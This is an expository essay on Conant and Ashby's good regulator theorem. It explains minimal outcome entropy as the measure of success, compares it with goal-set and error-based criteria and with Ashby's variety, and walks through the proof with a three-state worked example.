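# The good regulator theorem's measure of success: minimal outcome entropy under a fixed distribution of system states

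## The regulation problem that Conant and Ashby studied

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". In cybernetics, a regulator is anything that acts to keep some result steady while circumstances change, such as a heating controller, an airport control tower, or the centre in a cow's brain that governs blood temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that any good regulator must also be, in some sense, a model of the thing it regulates.

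W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was a British psychiatrist and pathologist who worked on a theory of the nervous system in his spare time. The University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* describes his hospital work, the homeostat, an electro-mechanical machine of 1948 that could adapt its own behaviour, and the two influential books that followed, *Design for a Brain* and *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He took a post at the University of Illinois at the start of the 1960s and stayed until he retired in 1970, the year of the theorem. Roger Conant worked in information engineering at the same university's Chicago campus. In *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, Conant (1969) had tied regulation to the amount of information that a regulator shares with the system it works against. That result led the two men to suspect that regulation and modelling might be more closely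 connected than anyone had shown, and they wrote the joint paper to try to show it.

### What the paper claims, and why necessity matters

Conant and Ashby's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", makes a universal claim. In the abstract, they limit the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", which must be isomorphic with the system, meaning roughly that the two match in structure. The abstract thus replaces "good" with two conditions, success and simplicity, and both must be defined before the claim can be proved.

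In 1970, engineers were already modelling air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the movement of money between banks. Models were accepted as useful, but that did not make them necessary. A designer could spend a year modelling the traffic around an airport, only to find that a few rules of thumb would have done the job. Conant and Ashby write of the "nagging fear" that such work will turn out to be wasted. A proof that a model is necessary would remove that fear. It would also justify starting any such project by building a model, since the project would have to produce one eventually.

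Many people had suggested that the brain works by building a model of its surroundings, but as far as Conant and Ashby knew, they had offered this only as a possibility. If the brain is a regulator that keeps its owner alive, and every successful and simple regulator must be a model, then the brain must be a model too, and experimenters know what to look for. Conant and Ashby compare this with the study of the heart. Two centuries earlier, people assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but hydraulic engineers now know what a pump ought to do and can measure how well a heart does it. The theorem was meant to supply the same kind of standard for the brain, and Conant and Ashby thought it could be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

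This is a lot to conclude from a short proof, and people have relied on it ever since. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) trace the idea's influence on control theory, where it became the internal model principle, and on cognitive science, where they still see it in some work on the free energy principle, a theory of how living things and brains maintain themselves. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield treats today's research on complex systems as reviving and extending the cybernetics it came from.

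People have doubted the theorem for about as long as they have read it in detail. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated or robotic creatures, have many examples of agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues add that, even on its own terms, the theorem does not establish what the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims, because it leaves out the regulators that they call unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits the 1970 work with inspiring many people but objects that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Whether that objection is fair depends on the premises, which are few and quite simple when stated without the cybernetic vocabulary.

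### States, responses and outcomes

On each occasion, the regulator faces a *system state* from a fixed set S and produces a *response* from a set R. The state and response together determine an *outcome* in a set Z. In the airport example, the states include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, the responses are events in the control tower, and the outcomes are everything that may happen at the airport, good and bad.

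The rule that turns a state and a response into an outcome is a function, which Conant and Ashby write as ψ:

Z = ψ(R, S)

With finitely many states and responses, ψ is an outcome table with one outcome for each combination of state and response. The same response to the same state always leads to the same outcome.

The *state distribution* p(S) gives the relative frequency of each state. The regulator may act at random, so Conant and Ashby describe it by a conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives the probability of each response in each state. A regulator that always does the same thing in the same state is a special case, in which every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

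The three ingredients fix the probability of every outcome. To find p(z), take every pair of response and state that leads to z and add up the probabilities of those pairs:

p(z) = Σ p(s) · p(r|s), over all pairs (r, s) with ψ(r, s) = z

The designer cannot change the outcome table or the frequencies of the states, so finding a good regulator means finding a good p(R|S). Conant and Ashby allow the frequencies to change slowly, in which case the theorem applies to any period over which p(S) is roughly constant.

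Allowing p(R|S) to be any conditional distribution is a strong assumption, because the response may then depend on the exact state, which the regulator must somehow receive in time to act on it. Conant and Ashby call this cause-controlled regulation. In error-controlled regulation, by contrast, the regulator detects a disturbance only through the damage it has already done. A cow regulates its blood temperature in both ways. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold air. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because some variation in the outcome always remains, and they set up the theorem with cause control in mind, though they think much of the argument holds for both.

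This makes the ordinary room thermostat a rather bad example, though it is the first one most people think of. In the discussion beneath *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online explainer, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and has no information about the weather, which is the state. He thinks the theorem does not cover such devices. Others reply that one can divide the feedback loop into time steps and treat each separately. A heating controller with its sensor on the outside wall fits the set-up directly. The outdoor temperature is the state, the boiler setting is the response, and the indoor temperature is the outcome.

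### Entropy as a measure of spread

A regulator is supposed to keep the outcome steady, so a measure of success needs to capture how far the outcomes vary. Conant and Ashby mention more than one such measure, but the theorem uses *entropy*, which comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For outcomes with probabilities p(z), the entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

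where the sum runs over all outcomes, and an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing. One way to read the formula is as an average of surprise. The quantity −log₂ p(z) is small for a likely outcome and large for an unlikely one: 1 bit for an outcome of probability 0.5, about 2.32 bits for an outcome of probability 0.2. Entropy is the mean of these values, each weighted by how often its outcome occurs.

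Take two possible outcomes and three different regulators. Under the first, the outcomes are equally likely, (0.5, 0.5), and

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.

Under the second they have probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and

H ≈ 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 0.722 bits.

Under the third, one outcome is certain, so the distribution is (1, 0) and H = 0. Entropy falls as the distribution becomes more lopsided, and it is zero only when the outcome never varies.

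In the theorem, a regulator is *optimal* if it makes H(Z) as small as any regulator can, given the outcome table and the state distribution, though this minimum need not be zero. H(Z) depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so swapping the probabilities of a disastrous outcome and a good one doesn't change it.

### Average-case and worst-case conditions

Suppose a household wants its rooms between 19 °C and 25 °C, the range Virgo and colleagues use in their example of a good thermostat. The heating controller with the outdoor sensor keeps them in this range every night except during hard frosts, when it sets the heating too low. Is it a good controller?

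One way to judge the controller is by the fraction of nights on which it keeps the rooms in range. If hard frost comes on one night in a hundred, that fraction is 99%, which satisfies a household that asks for 95%. This is an *average-case* condition, because it weights each state by its probability. A household with a newborn might ask for a temperature in range every night, whatever the weather. The controller fails this *worst-case* condition because it gives the wrong result in one of the listed states, hard frost.

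In a colder town, where one night in five brings hard frost, the same controller responds to every outdoor temperature exactly as before. But its score drops from 99% to 80% and it no longer satisfies the first household, because an average-case verdict depends on how often each state occurs. The second household's verdict stays the same. Its worst-case verdict depends only on which states are on the list, so a failure in any of them counts, however rare that state is.

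I̶t follows that the two kinds of condition also constrain a controller differently.

If a household sets the first condition, its installer has little reason to fix the frost setting while frost is rare. The second condition makes that setting as urgent as any other.

The entropy criterion is a kind of average. H(Z) is calculated from p(Z), which depends on p(S), so a state counts towards the result only in proportion to how often it occurs. It is an unusual average, though, because outcomes can't be scored one at a time, as the household can do when it marks each night as a success or a failure. How much an outcome adds to the spread depends on what happens in all the other states.

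### A system with three states

A small example of the regulation problem has three system states (s1, s2 and s3), two responses (r1 and r2) and three outcomes (a, b and c).

| System state | Probability | Outcome of r1 | Outcome of r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.5 | a | b |
| s2 | 0.3 | a | c |
| s3 | 0.2 | b | c |

A regulator that gives r1 every time produces a in the first two states and b in the third. The outcome probabilities are then 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, and the entropy is about 0.722 bits. A regulator that gives r2 every time produces b half the time and c half the time, for an entropy of 1 bit. A third regulator tosses a fair coin in every state to choose between r1 and r2. Its outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and its entropy is about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 for three outcomes.

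No regulator can bring the entropy to zero here, because no single outcome can be reached from every state: a can't be reached from s3, b from s2, or c from s1. Every regulator therefore fails a worst-case requirement for one particular outcome, such as "a on every occasion". That requirement can't help us choose among regulators, but the entropy criterion still ranks them.

The table also shows why entropy cannot be used to score the response to each state separately: the effect of one response depends on how the regulator responds to the other states. If the regulator responds to s1 with r1, then s1 never produces b, so getting b in s3 adds a second outcome and raises the entropy. If it responds to s1 with r2, then b is already the outcome half the time, so getting b in s3 as well makes the distribution more uneven and lowers the entropy.

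State s3 has probability 0.2, and that probability alone determines how much weight the state gets in the measure of success. If the table gave s3 a probability of one in a million, a poor choice there would barely affect H(Z). But Conant and Ashby wanted to show what a regulator *must* be. If success is measured by an entropy under p(S), what can success require a regulator to do, and in which states?

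## Three measures of success in the 1970 paper

Conant and Ashby first give a worst-case condition for good regulation, then mention an average-case condition based on the size of errors, and finally settle on minimal outcome entropy, H(Z). The hunter and airport examples, which make the idea of a good regulator easy to accept, illustrate the worst-case condition, but the proof uses entropy.

### A good outcome for every disturbance

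The worst-case condition comes from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). Besides states, responses and outcomes, it needs a set D of disturbances, such as snow or a mechanical emergency at an airport, and a set G of good outcomes, which is a part of Z. Each disturbance d leads to a state φ(d) and a response ρ(d). The regulator is good if and only if the outcome is in G "for all values of D":

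ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every d in D

Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant as it flies past. D consists of variations in the bird's angle, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The states describe the bird and the gun, the responses are events in the hunter's brain, and G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. A hunter who misses only when there is both a strong crosswind and low sun is not a good regulator, even if those conditions rarely coincide.

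ρ must assign to each disturbance a response that leads to a good outcome. Conant and Ashby add that ρ must be a mapping, with a response to every disturbance. Without this condition, the empty set would qualify, because a regulator with no responses never gives a bad one.

This definition doesn't use probability or need a numerical scale, and it covers regulators with memory as long as the sets include the relevant earlier events. Conant and Ashby write that the definition had withstood twenty years of scrutiny and covers the great majority of accepted cases. Ashby had long used much the same idea. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he counts a regulator as successful if all the outcomes fall within an acceptable set, such as 36 to 37 °C for a heated water bath, and he matches his terms to Sommerhoff's one by one. Virgo and colleagues later returned to goal sets for their own theorem.

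The strictness of the condition depends on which disturbances the designer includes in D. If D doesn't include fog, the hunter's misses in fog don't count against him. The designer must also decide which outcomes belong in G, a decision the entropy criterion does not require.

### Errors on a scale, and spread without one

When outcomes are numbers, one can judge a regulator by how far they fall from a target t. The usual way is to square each error, average the squares using the outcome probabilities, and take the square root:

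r.m.s. error = √(Σ p(z) · (z − t)²)

A regulator then succeeds if this root-mean-square error is small enough. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but a rare error still adds little to the average.

Conant and Ashby choose entropy instead, because it also works when one can classify outcomes but not measure them. Their examples are the species of fish in a trawler's catch and the chain of amino acids produced by a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. A cod and a herring have no natural distance between them, so one cannot calculate an r.m.s. error, but one can calculate H(Z) from the frequency of each species alone.

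That is a good reason to prefer entropy to r.m.s. error, but not to a goal set, which works just as well for fish because the skipper can list the species worth catching. Conant and Ashby don't explain why they gave up the goal set. Entropy does have a practical advantage, since it still ranks regulators when none can succeed every time, as in the three-state example.

Entropy also suited the way Ashby thought about regulation. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he imagines testing two water baths for a day each against similar disturbances, then choosing the one whose temperature record gives him no information about the disturbances. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell how hot it is outside. If a regulator's job is to block information, a quantity from information theory is a natural measure of its success.

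Conant and Ashby say that entropy and r.m.s. error tend to be similar for outcomes on an additive scale, and that both are zero when the outcome is constant. But r.m.s. error is zero only if the constant value is also the target, and entropy can be zero even if the outcome differs in states of probability zero. They concede that mathematicians can devise examples to show that the two measures are "essentially independent". Ordinary cases can show this too. Suppose a household wants 22 °C and accepts anything from 19 °C to 25 °C.

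| Controller | Indoor temperature | r.m.s. error | H(Z) | In range every night? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 °C on half the nights, 23 °C on the other half | 1 °C | 1 bit | Yes |
| B | 22 °C on 99% of nights, 2 °C on 1% | 2 °C | about 0.081 bits | No |

Controller A is better by r.m.s. error and by the goal set, but B has much lower entropy. If B's bad nights were at 12 °C instead of 2 °C, its r.m.s. error would fall to 1 °C, but its entropy would stay the same because H(Z) doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

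The three-state table from the previous section shows a sharper conflict. Suppose that outcome a is bad and that b and c are both good. Always giving r2 then meets the goal-set criterion, but always giving r1 has lower entropy, 0.722 bits against 1 bit. Switching from r2 to r1 only in s3 makes b the outcome 70% of the time and c the rest, which lowers the entropy to about 0.881 bits. This is the lowest value for any deterministic regulator that always avoids a, but it is still higher than 0.722. A designer who minimises H(Z) therefore gets the bad outcome four times out of five, even though it could have been avoided entirely.

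### Regulators that are reliably bad

Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem, imagines a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty. The entropy of the room's temperature is close to zero, so by this measure the thermostat is an excellent regulator. If the target were 70 °F, its r.m.s. error would be about 280 °F, and no sensible goal set would include 350 °F. Ashby had written in 1956 that a thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits and that these must be the desired limits. H(Z) does not measure whether the second requirement is met.

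In an online discussion of the theorem, one critic describes a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator could work against this, but chance events would sometimes defeat it, so the streets would be clean only on some days. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are full of garbage every day. Because that outcome never varies, doing nothing is optimal by the theorem's measure.

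The objection holds even without the unforeseeable chance events in the critic's story, which Conant and Ashby's set-up rules out because the state and the response fix the outcome. Suppose that on 30% of days there is so much garbage that cleaning makes no difference, and that on the other 70% cleaning works. A regulator that sees which kind of day it is, and cleans whenever this helps, has clean streets on 70% of days and an entropy of about 0.881 bits. A regulator that never cleans has dirty streets every day and an entropy of zero. Counting clean days favors the first regulator, but the goal-set criterion can't separate the two because neither has clean streets every day.

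One reply is that the critics have misunderstood the word "good", which here means good at keeping the outcome regular, whether or not the outcome is desirable. Conant and Ashby do say plainly that by successful regulation they mean minimal H(Z). This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help much with their conclusion about the brain. They describe the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival, and survival is a goal. If the outcomes are "survives" and "dies", certain death has the same zero entropy as certain survival.

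Low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it isn't sufficient. If only one outcome is good, and the regulator can reach it from every state, then reaching it every time makes H(Z) zero. If k outcomes are good, a regulator that always reaches one of them keeps H(Z) at or below log₂ k, the value when all k are equally likely. But H(Z) doesn't have to be as low as possible, as the example with good outcomes b and c shows.

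The trouble may lie in the choice of outcome variable. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby points out that a searchlight following an aircraft swings widely relative to the ground while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. One can restate many goals as "keep this constant" by picking the right variable. That answers the complaint that regulation means immobility, but a searchlight that always points ten degrees behind the aircraft also keeps a constant angle to it, so the entropy of that angle is zero too.

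A defender of the entropy measure in the online discussion proposed adding noise to bad results, with more noise for worse ones. In the garbage example, a clean day could be recorded as "clean" and a dirty day as "dirty" followed by the results of three fair coin tosses. Doing nothing then has an entropy of 3 bits, while cleaning whenever it helps has about 0.881 + 0.3 × 3 ≈ 1.78 bits, so the better policy has the lower entropy. With a single toss, the entropies would be 1 bit and about 1.18 bits, and doing nothing would still have the lower one. The designer therefore has to know which results are bad, and roughly how bad, before choosing the number of tosses. The noise also breaks the rule that state and response determine the outcome, and the defender conceded that the 1970 proof does not work with this construction.

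### Variety, or counting without probabilities

In earlier work, Ashby called the limit log₂ k *variety*. He defined the variety of a set as the number of distinct elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits, whatever the chance of drawing each card. British traffic lights show four combinations, so their variety is 2 bits. Two of the combinations last 25 seconds each and the other two last 5 seconds each, and Ashby calculates an entropy of 1.63 bits from the rounded probabilities. Entropy is greatest when all the probabilities are equal, and Ashby notes that it then equals the variety.

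Ashby used variety to show how far a regulator can reduce the number of outcomes. He describes a game in which an opponent moves first, the regulator sees the move and responds, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose that the opponent has nine moves, the regulator has three responses, and no response gives the same outcome to two different moves. Any one outcome can then cover at most three moves, one for each response, so the nine moves must lead to at least three outcomes. With V for variety in bits, the general rule for such tables is

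V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. To produce fewer outcomes than the law allows, a regulator needs more responses. The law doesn't always give the lowest achievable number of outcomes. In the three-state example, each response repeats an outcome, so the table doesn't meet the law's condition. Ashby's extended version for tables with repeats gives a minimum of one outcome, but no regulator in the example can achieve fewer than two.

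In the game, Ashby counts the outcomes that would occur if the opponent made every possible move at least once, so a move made once a century counts as much as one made daily. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby (1958) says that the law uses concepts "more primitive than those used by entropy", and counting outcomes does not require a probability distribution. But he proves the law without reference to a target, so variety, like entropy, does not distinguish good outcomes from bad. For example, the outcomes of the 350 °F thermostat have a variety of zero bits if it holds that temperature constantly.

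For a regulator that always gives the same response to the same state, there is an exact link between variety and the entropy criterion. Each state leads to one definite outcome. Suppose that k different outcomes occur across all the states. Whatever p(S) is, all the probability falls on those k outcomes, so H(Z) can't exceed log₂ k. Some distributions also reach this limit. For each outcome, take the states that lead to it and give them a total probability of 1/k. The k outcomes are then equally likely, and the entropy is exactly log₂ k. Therefore

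max H(Z) over all p(S) = log₂ k

and the right-hand side is the variety of the outcomes. Variety is the entropy that the regulator would have under the least favourable state distribution, which makes it the worst-case counterpart of the entropy criterion. A designer who knows how often each state occurs can minimise H(Z). A designer who has no idea, and wants the lowest entropy that holds under any frequencies, should minimise the number of outcomes.

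The link can fail for regulators that act at random. Suppose a regulator produces outcome A with probability 0.9 and outcome B with probability 0.1 in every state. Its two possible outcomes give it a variety of 1 bit, but its outcome entropy is about 0.469 bits under every p(S).

In the three-state example there are eight deterministic regulators. Two of them produce all three outcomes and have a variety of about 1.585 bits. The other six each give the same outcome in two of the states and a different one in the remaining state. There are three ways to pair the states:

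| States that share an outcome | Shared outcome | Its probability | H(Z) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | a | 0.8 | 0.722 bits | 1 bit |
| s1 and s3 | b | 0.7 | 0.881 bits | 1 bit |
| s2 and s3 | c | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Variety rules out the two regulators with three outcomes but does not distinguish among the rest. Entropy ranks the pairings, but only because s1 is common and s3 is rare. If these two states exchanged probabilities, pairing s2 with s3 would have the lowest entropy and pairing s1 with s2 the highest, while every pairing would still have a variety of 1 bit.

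## How minimal entropy rules out random outcomes

Using H(Z) as the measure of success, Conant and Ashby prove their theorem in a few paragraphs. They first show that under an optimal regulator, each system state leads to only one outcome. Then they remove any randomness that remains in the regulator's responses.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof keeps the earlier set-up of a deterministic outcome table, a fixed state distribution, and a free choice of p(R|S), which lets the response depend on the exact state. Conant and Ashby write π for the set of conditional distributions that minimize H(Z).

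Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, complains that Conant and Ashby never state their assumption that the regulator observes the system state directly. They start with a regulator that acts on some input, then replace that input with the state in their mathematics, which changes the problem. The proof needs the assumption because its main step changes the regulator's response to one state and leaves its responses to all the others unchanged. A regulator that can't tell two states apart can't change its response to only one of them, and later versions of the theorem treat such regulators separately.

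Quite different outcome distributions can have the same entropy, so two optimal regulators might produce different p(Z). Conant and Ashby also assume that this never happens, because allowing for it "would merely complicate this proof" without changing anything essential.

### The lemma

The lemma is that every time a given state sj occurs, an optimal regulator's response leads to the same outcome. The regulator may still choose at random among several responses, as long as they all lead to that outcome.

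The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to sj with r1, which leads to z1, and sometimes with r2, which leads to a different outcome z2. Suppose also that z1 is at least as common as z2 overall. Now change the regulator slightly, so that it gives r1 a little more often in sj and r2 a little less. If the pair (r1, sj) gains a probability of Δ, the pair (r2, sj) loses the same amount, and

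p(z1) becomes p(z1) + Δ

p(z2) becomes p(z2) − Δ

No other outcome probability changes, because the table is deterministic and the regulator does what it did before in every other state. The two probabilities are now further apart. Any such increase in imbalance lowers entropy, a property Conant and Ashby call "useful and fundamental", so the changed regulator has a lower H(Z). This contradicts the optimality of the original regulator, so the original can't have been mixing z1 and z2.

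They don't prove the property of entropy, but it takes only a line of calculus. Two terms of the sum depend on Δ, and differentiating them gives

dH/dΔ = log₂ [(p(z2) − Δ) / (p(z1) + Δ)]

The fraction is below 1 for any Δ above zero, so its logarithm is negative and H(Z) keeps falling until the regulator no longer gives r2 in sj. If z1 and z2 start out equally common, the derivative is zero at Δ = 0 and negative for any larger Δ. Wentworth explains this case without calculus by noting that a regulator that always picks one of two equally common outcomes makes that outcome more common than the other, so either choice gives lower entropy than mixing them.

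The more common outcome here means the one with the higher overall probability, even if it is less frequent within sj. In the three-state example, suppose a regulator always gives r1 in s1 and s3, but in s2 gives r1 10% of the time and r2 90% of the time. Outcome c is then nine times as frequent as a within s2. But s1 always produces a, so the overall probabilities are 0.53 for a, 0.27 for c and 0.2 for b, with an entropy of about 1.46 bits. The lemma's change is to always give r1 in s2, which produces a and lowers the entropy to 0.722 bits. Always giving r2 there, the regulator's more usual response, would raise it to about 1.49 bits.

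The 0.722 bits are the minimum for this example. To reach it, a regulator sends s1 and s2 to a, and sends s3 to b. It could equally send s3 to c, since a is out of reach from s3 and the other two outcomes are otherwise unused. One might expect that if b and c are equally good, a mixture of them is just as good. It isn't:

| How often s3 leads to b | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
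| Always | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.722 bits |
| 75% of the time | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.884 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.922 bits |
| 25% of the time | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.884 bits |
| Never | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.722 bits |

The regulator tosses the fair coin only in s3, which occurs on 20% of occasions. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the coin raises the outcome entropy by exactly 0.2 bits.

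### Why the minimum lies at a corner

The lemma has a more general geometric explanation. With three states and two responses, three numbers describe a regulator completely: the probability of r1 in s1, in s2 and in s3. Each lies between 0 and 1, so every possible regulator is a point in a cube. The eight corners are the deterministic regulators, and the regulator that gives each response probability 1/2 in every state is at the centre. With more states and responses the shape has more dimensions, but it is still convex (the straight line between any two regulators stays inside it) and its corners are still the deterministic regulators.

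Entropy is a *concave* function of the outcome probabilities: the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, and strictly greater unless the distributions are the same or one has weight zero. Mixing regulators mixes their outcome distributions in the same proportions, since each p(z) is a sum of terms p(s) · p(r|s) with p(s) fixed. So H(Z) is concave over the whole cube.

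Any random regulator is a mixture of corners. The one at the centre, for example, behaves as if it picked one of the eight deterministic regulators with equal probability on each occasion. The entropies of those eight average about 1.02 bits, while the entropy at the centre is about 1.56 bits. The lowest of the eight entropies can't be above their average, so at least one corner does at least as well as the mixture. The same argument works for every random regulator, so some deterministic regulator always reaches the minimum.

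That alone is weaker than the lemma, because it leaves open whether a random regulator could tie with the best corner. The online post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* settles this by considering one observation at a time. A regulator that randomises between r1 and r2 in some state is a mixture of two regulators, one that always gives r1 there and one that always gives r2. If their entropies differ, the one with lower entropy beats the mixture. If the entropies are equal but the outcome distributions differ, both beat it, as at the two ends of the table above. The mixture ties with the better regulator only when the two distributions are identical, which with a deterministic table means that r1 and r2 have the same outcome in that state.

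The argument also works if the outcome table involves chance, so that the same state and response can lead to different outcomes. No regulator can then make the outcome a function of the state, but an optimal one still randomises only between responses that give the same overall distribution of outcomes.

Most measures of success don't penalize randomness in this way. An online note about reinforcement learning, *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), proposes replacing minimal entropy with the highest probability of reaching a chosen goal state, and its author expects the theorem to survive the change. Part of it does, because the probability of reaching a goal is a linear function of the regulator and so also has its best value at some corner of the cube. At least one of the best regulators would therefore still be deterministic. But a linear function can be constant along an edge. If a is the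 goal in the three-state example, then b, c and a coin toss between them are equally useless in s3, so a regulator can toss the coin there without losing anything, and the lemma would be false. Minimizing entropy excludes the coin toss because entropy is strictly concave, even where there is no reason to prefer b to c.

### Removing the leftover randomness

The lemma leaves only one kind of randomness possible, a random choice between responses that lead to the same outcome in a given state. We can add a third response to the example, r3, which leads to outcome a in s1, as r1 does, and has the same outcomes as r2 in the other states. An optimal regulator can then toss a coin to choose between r1 and r3 whenever s1 occurs. Both responses lead to a, so H(Z) stays at 0.722 bits.

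For each state, Conant and Ashby arbitrarily choose one of the equivalent responses, set its probability to one and set the others to zero. No outcome probability changes, so the result is still in π, and it consists entirely of ones and zeros. They call it the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense" and describe optimal regulators that keep the randomness as unnecessarily complex.

How obvious the sense is depends on what one wants from simplicity. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, interprets it as minimal H(R|S), the average uncertainty about the response when one already knows the state:

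H(R|S) = Σ p(s) · H(R|S = s)

H(R|S) is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits when the regulator tosses a coin between r1 and r3 in s1, and zero when it always gives r1 in s1 and has no randomness elsewhere. Thobani doubts that removing randomness makes a regulator simpler from a designer's point of view, since one without noise may take more work to build. A loose valve that opens to a slightly different width each time is cheaper than a precise one, and the room may be equally warm with either. H(R|S) also doesn't distinguish between deterministic regulators. It is zero both for a regulator that gives the same response to everything and for one that follows a table with a million different entries.

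In the theorem, "simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't choose its actions at random, not that it has few parts or a short description.

### The exact statement

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses "are related to the events S by a mapping h". Written out with the assumptions, it comes to this. Let the outcome table be deterministic and the state distribution fixed, and let the regulator's response depend on the exact state in any way the designer likes. Then among the regulators with minimal H(Z) there is at least one with no randomness in its responses, and every such regulator follows a function h from states to responses:

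r = h(s)

The last part is close to a definition, because a regulator without randomness is a function from states to responses. The proof was needed to show that a designer can require such a function without increasing the outcome entropy. As Thobani points out, it shows only that if there is a good regulator, then some good regulator is a function of the state, so the "every" in the paper's title is too strong. The proof doesn't depend on whether h deserves to be called a model.

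The converse of the theorem is also false. In the original three-state example, only two of the eight functions from states to responses are optimal.

Those two regulators also contradict the assumption that all optimal regulators share one p(Z). One produces outcome b with probability 0.2 and never c, and the other produces c with probability 0.2 and never b. Outcomes b and c tie in s3 under any state distribution that makes a the right outcome for s1 and s2, so the contradiction doesn't depend on these particular probabilities. Failure in such a small example would be worrying if the proof relied on the assumption.

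The proof doesn't need to assume that all optimal regulators produce the same p(Z). The lemma compares one optimal regulator with a slightly changed version of itself, so other optimal regulators don't matter, and the second step keeps the p(Z) of the regulator it starts from. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also concludes that the assumption is unnecessary. Without it, one should speak of "a" simplest optimal regulator, since there may be several with different outcomes. Even a unique p(Z) wouldn't have justified "the", because the arbitrary choice between r1 and r3 already gives two different functions with identical outcomes.

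### Correct but slight

*Good Regulator Theorem*, whose author relied on Scholten's primer and had not read the 1970 paper, calls the theorem "almost trivial". It summarizes the theorem roughly as follows: if two states need different responses to reach the same final state, the regulator should respond to them differently. This is true when every state can reach one common outcome, but the theorem doesn't establish it in general. In the three-state example, s1 and s3 need different responses to reach b, yet a regulator that gives r1 to both is optimal.

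In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at the University of Illinois describes asking electrical engineers there about the internal model principle, a control theory result related to the good regulator theorem. One teacher didn't recognise it and, once it was explained, called it trivial and guessed that this was why nobody knew it. The student admits that the sample was skewed, and one teacher's reaction to a related result is weak evidence about the 1970 theorem. But a reply to the post, evidently from Wentworth, endorses the student's dismissive view of the original theorem.

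The proof supports that judgement better than the anecdote does. It consists of a standard fact about concave functions, followed by a simplifying step. The lemma is the more substantial part. It shows that under any optimal regulator, even an unnecessarily complex one, each system state that occurs leads to only one outcome.

As Conant and Ashby point out, this result also narrows the search for the best regulator to functions from states to responses. With n states and m responses, the designer has a finite list of mⁿ functions to choose from instead of a continuous range of probabilities. The list has 8 functions in the example and just over a million for ten states and four responses.

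The theorem doesn't help choose from the list. The right choice depends on p(S), and Conant and Ashby note that h will change as this distribution changes. For example, if s1 and s3 exchange probabilities, the best response to s2 switches from r1 to r2, even though s2 is as frequent as before.

A designer also can't count on finding the best function by improving the responses one state at a time. The regulator that gives r2 in s1 and s2 and r1 in s3 has an outcome entropy of 0.881 bits, and no partial or complete change to the response in a single state lowers it. The designer has to change the responses to s1 and s2 together to reach 0.722 bits.

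## What the response map is a model of

The proof ends with a function h from system states to responses, and Conant and Ashby call any regulator that follows such a function a model of its system. Less formally, they write that "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". At the airport, anyone who knows h and the positions of the aircraft can work out what the control tower will do. Most people expect more than that from a model, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge this difficulty more openly than the title of their 1970 paper suggests.

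### Looking for a definition of "model"

Conant and Ashby start with a simple case, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral with every length reduced to about a hundredth, and then alter it a little at a time. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, so its scale varies with direction. A Mercator map distorts distances, and a subway map keeps only the connections. Working models vary just as much. An electrical network can reproduce the flow of groundwater in Arizona in real time, but a model sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to the full-sized boat. Conant and Ashby find no natural boundary between models and other things.

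Conant and Ashby hoped that isomorphism would settle what "model" means, but outside the theory of finite groups, where the idea began, it has almost as many definitions as "model" has. They concede that one could seemingly "make practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, and then adjust the definitions to make it true. They then choose one relation that they consider worth stating. Since they chose it openly, it is fair to judge the theorem by it, but the title and abstract then have to be read in the same restricted sense.

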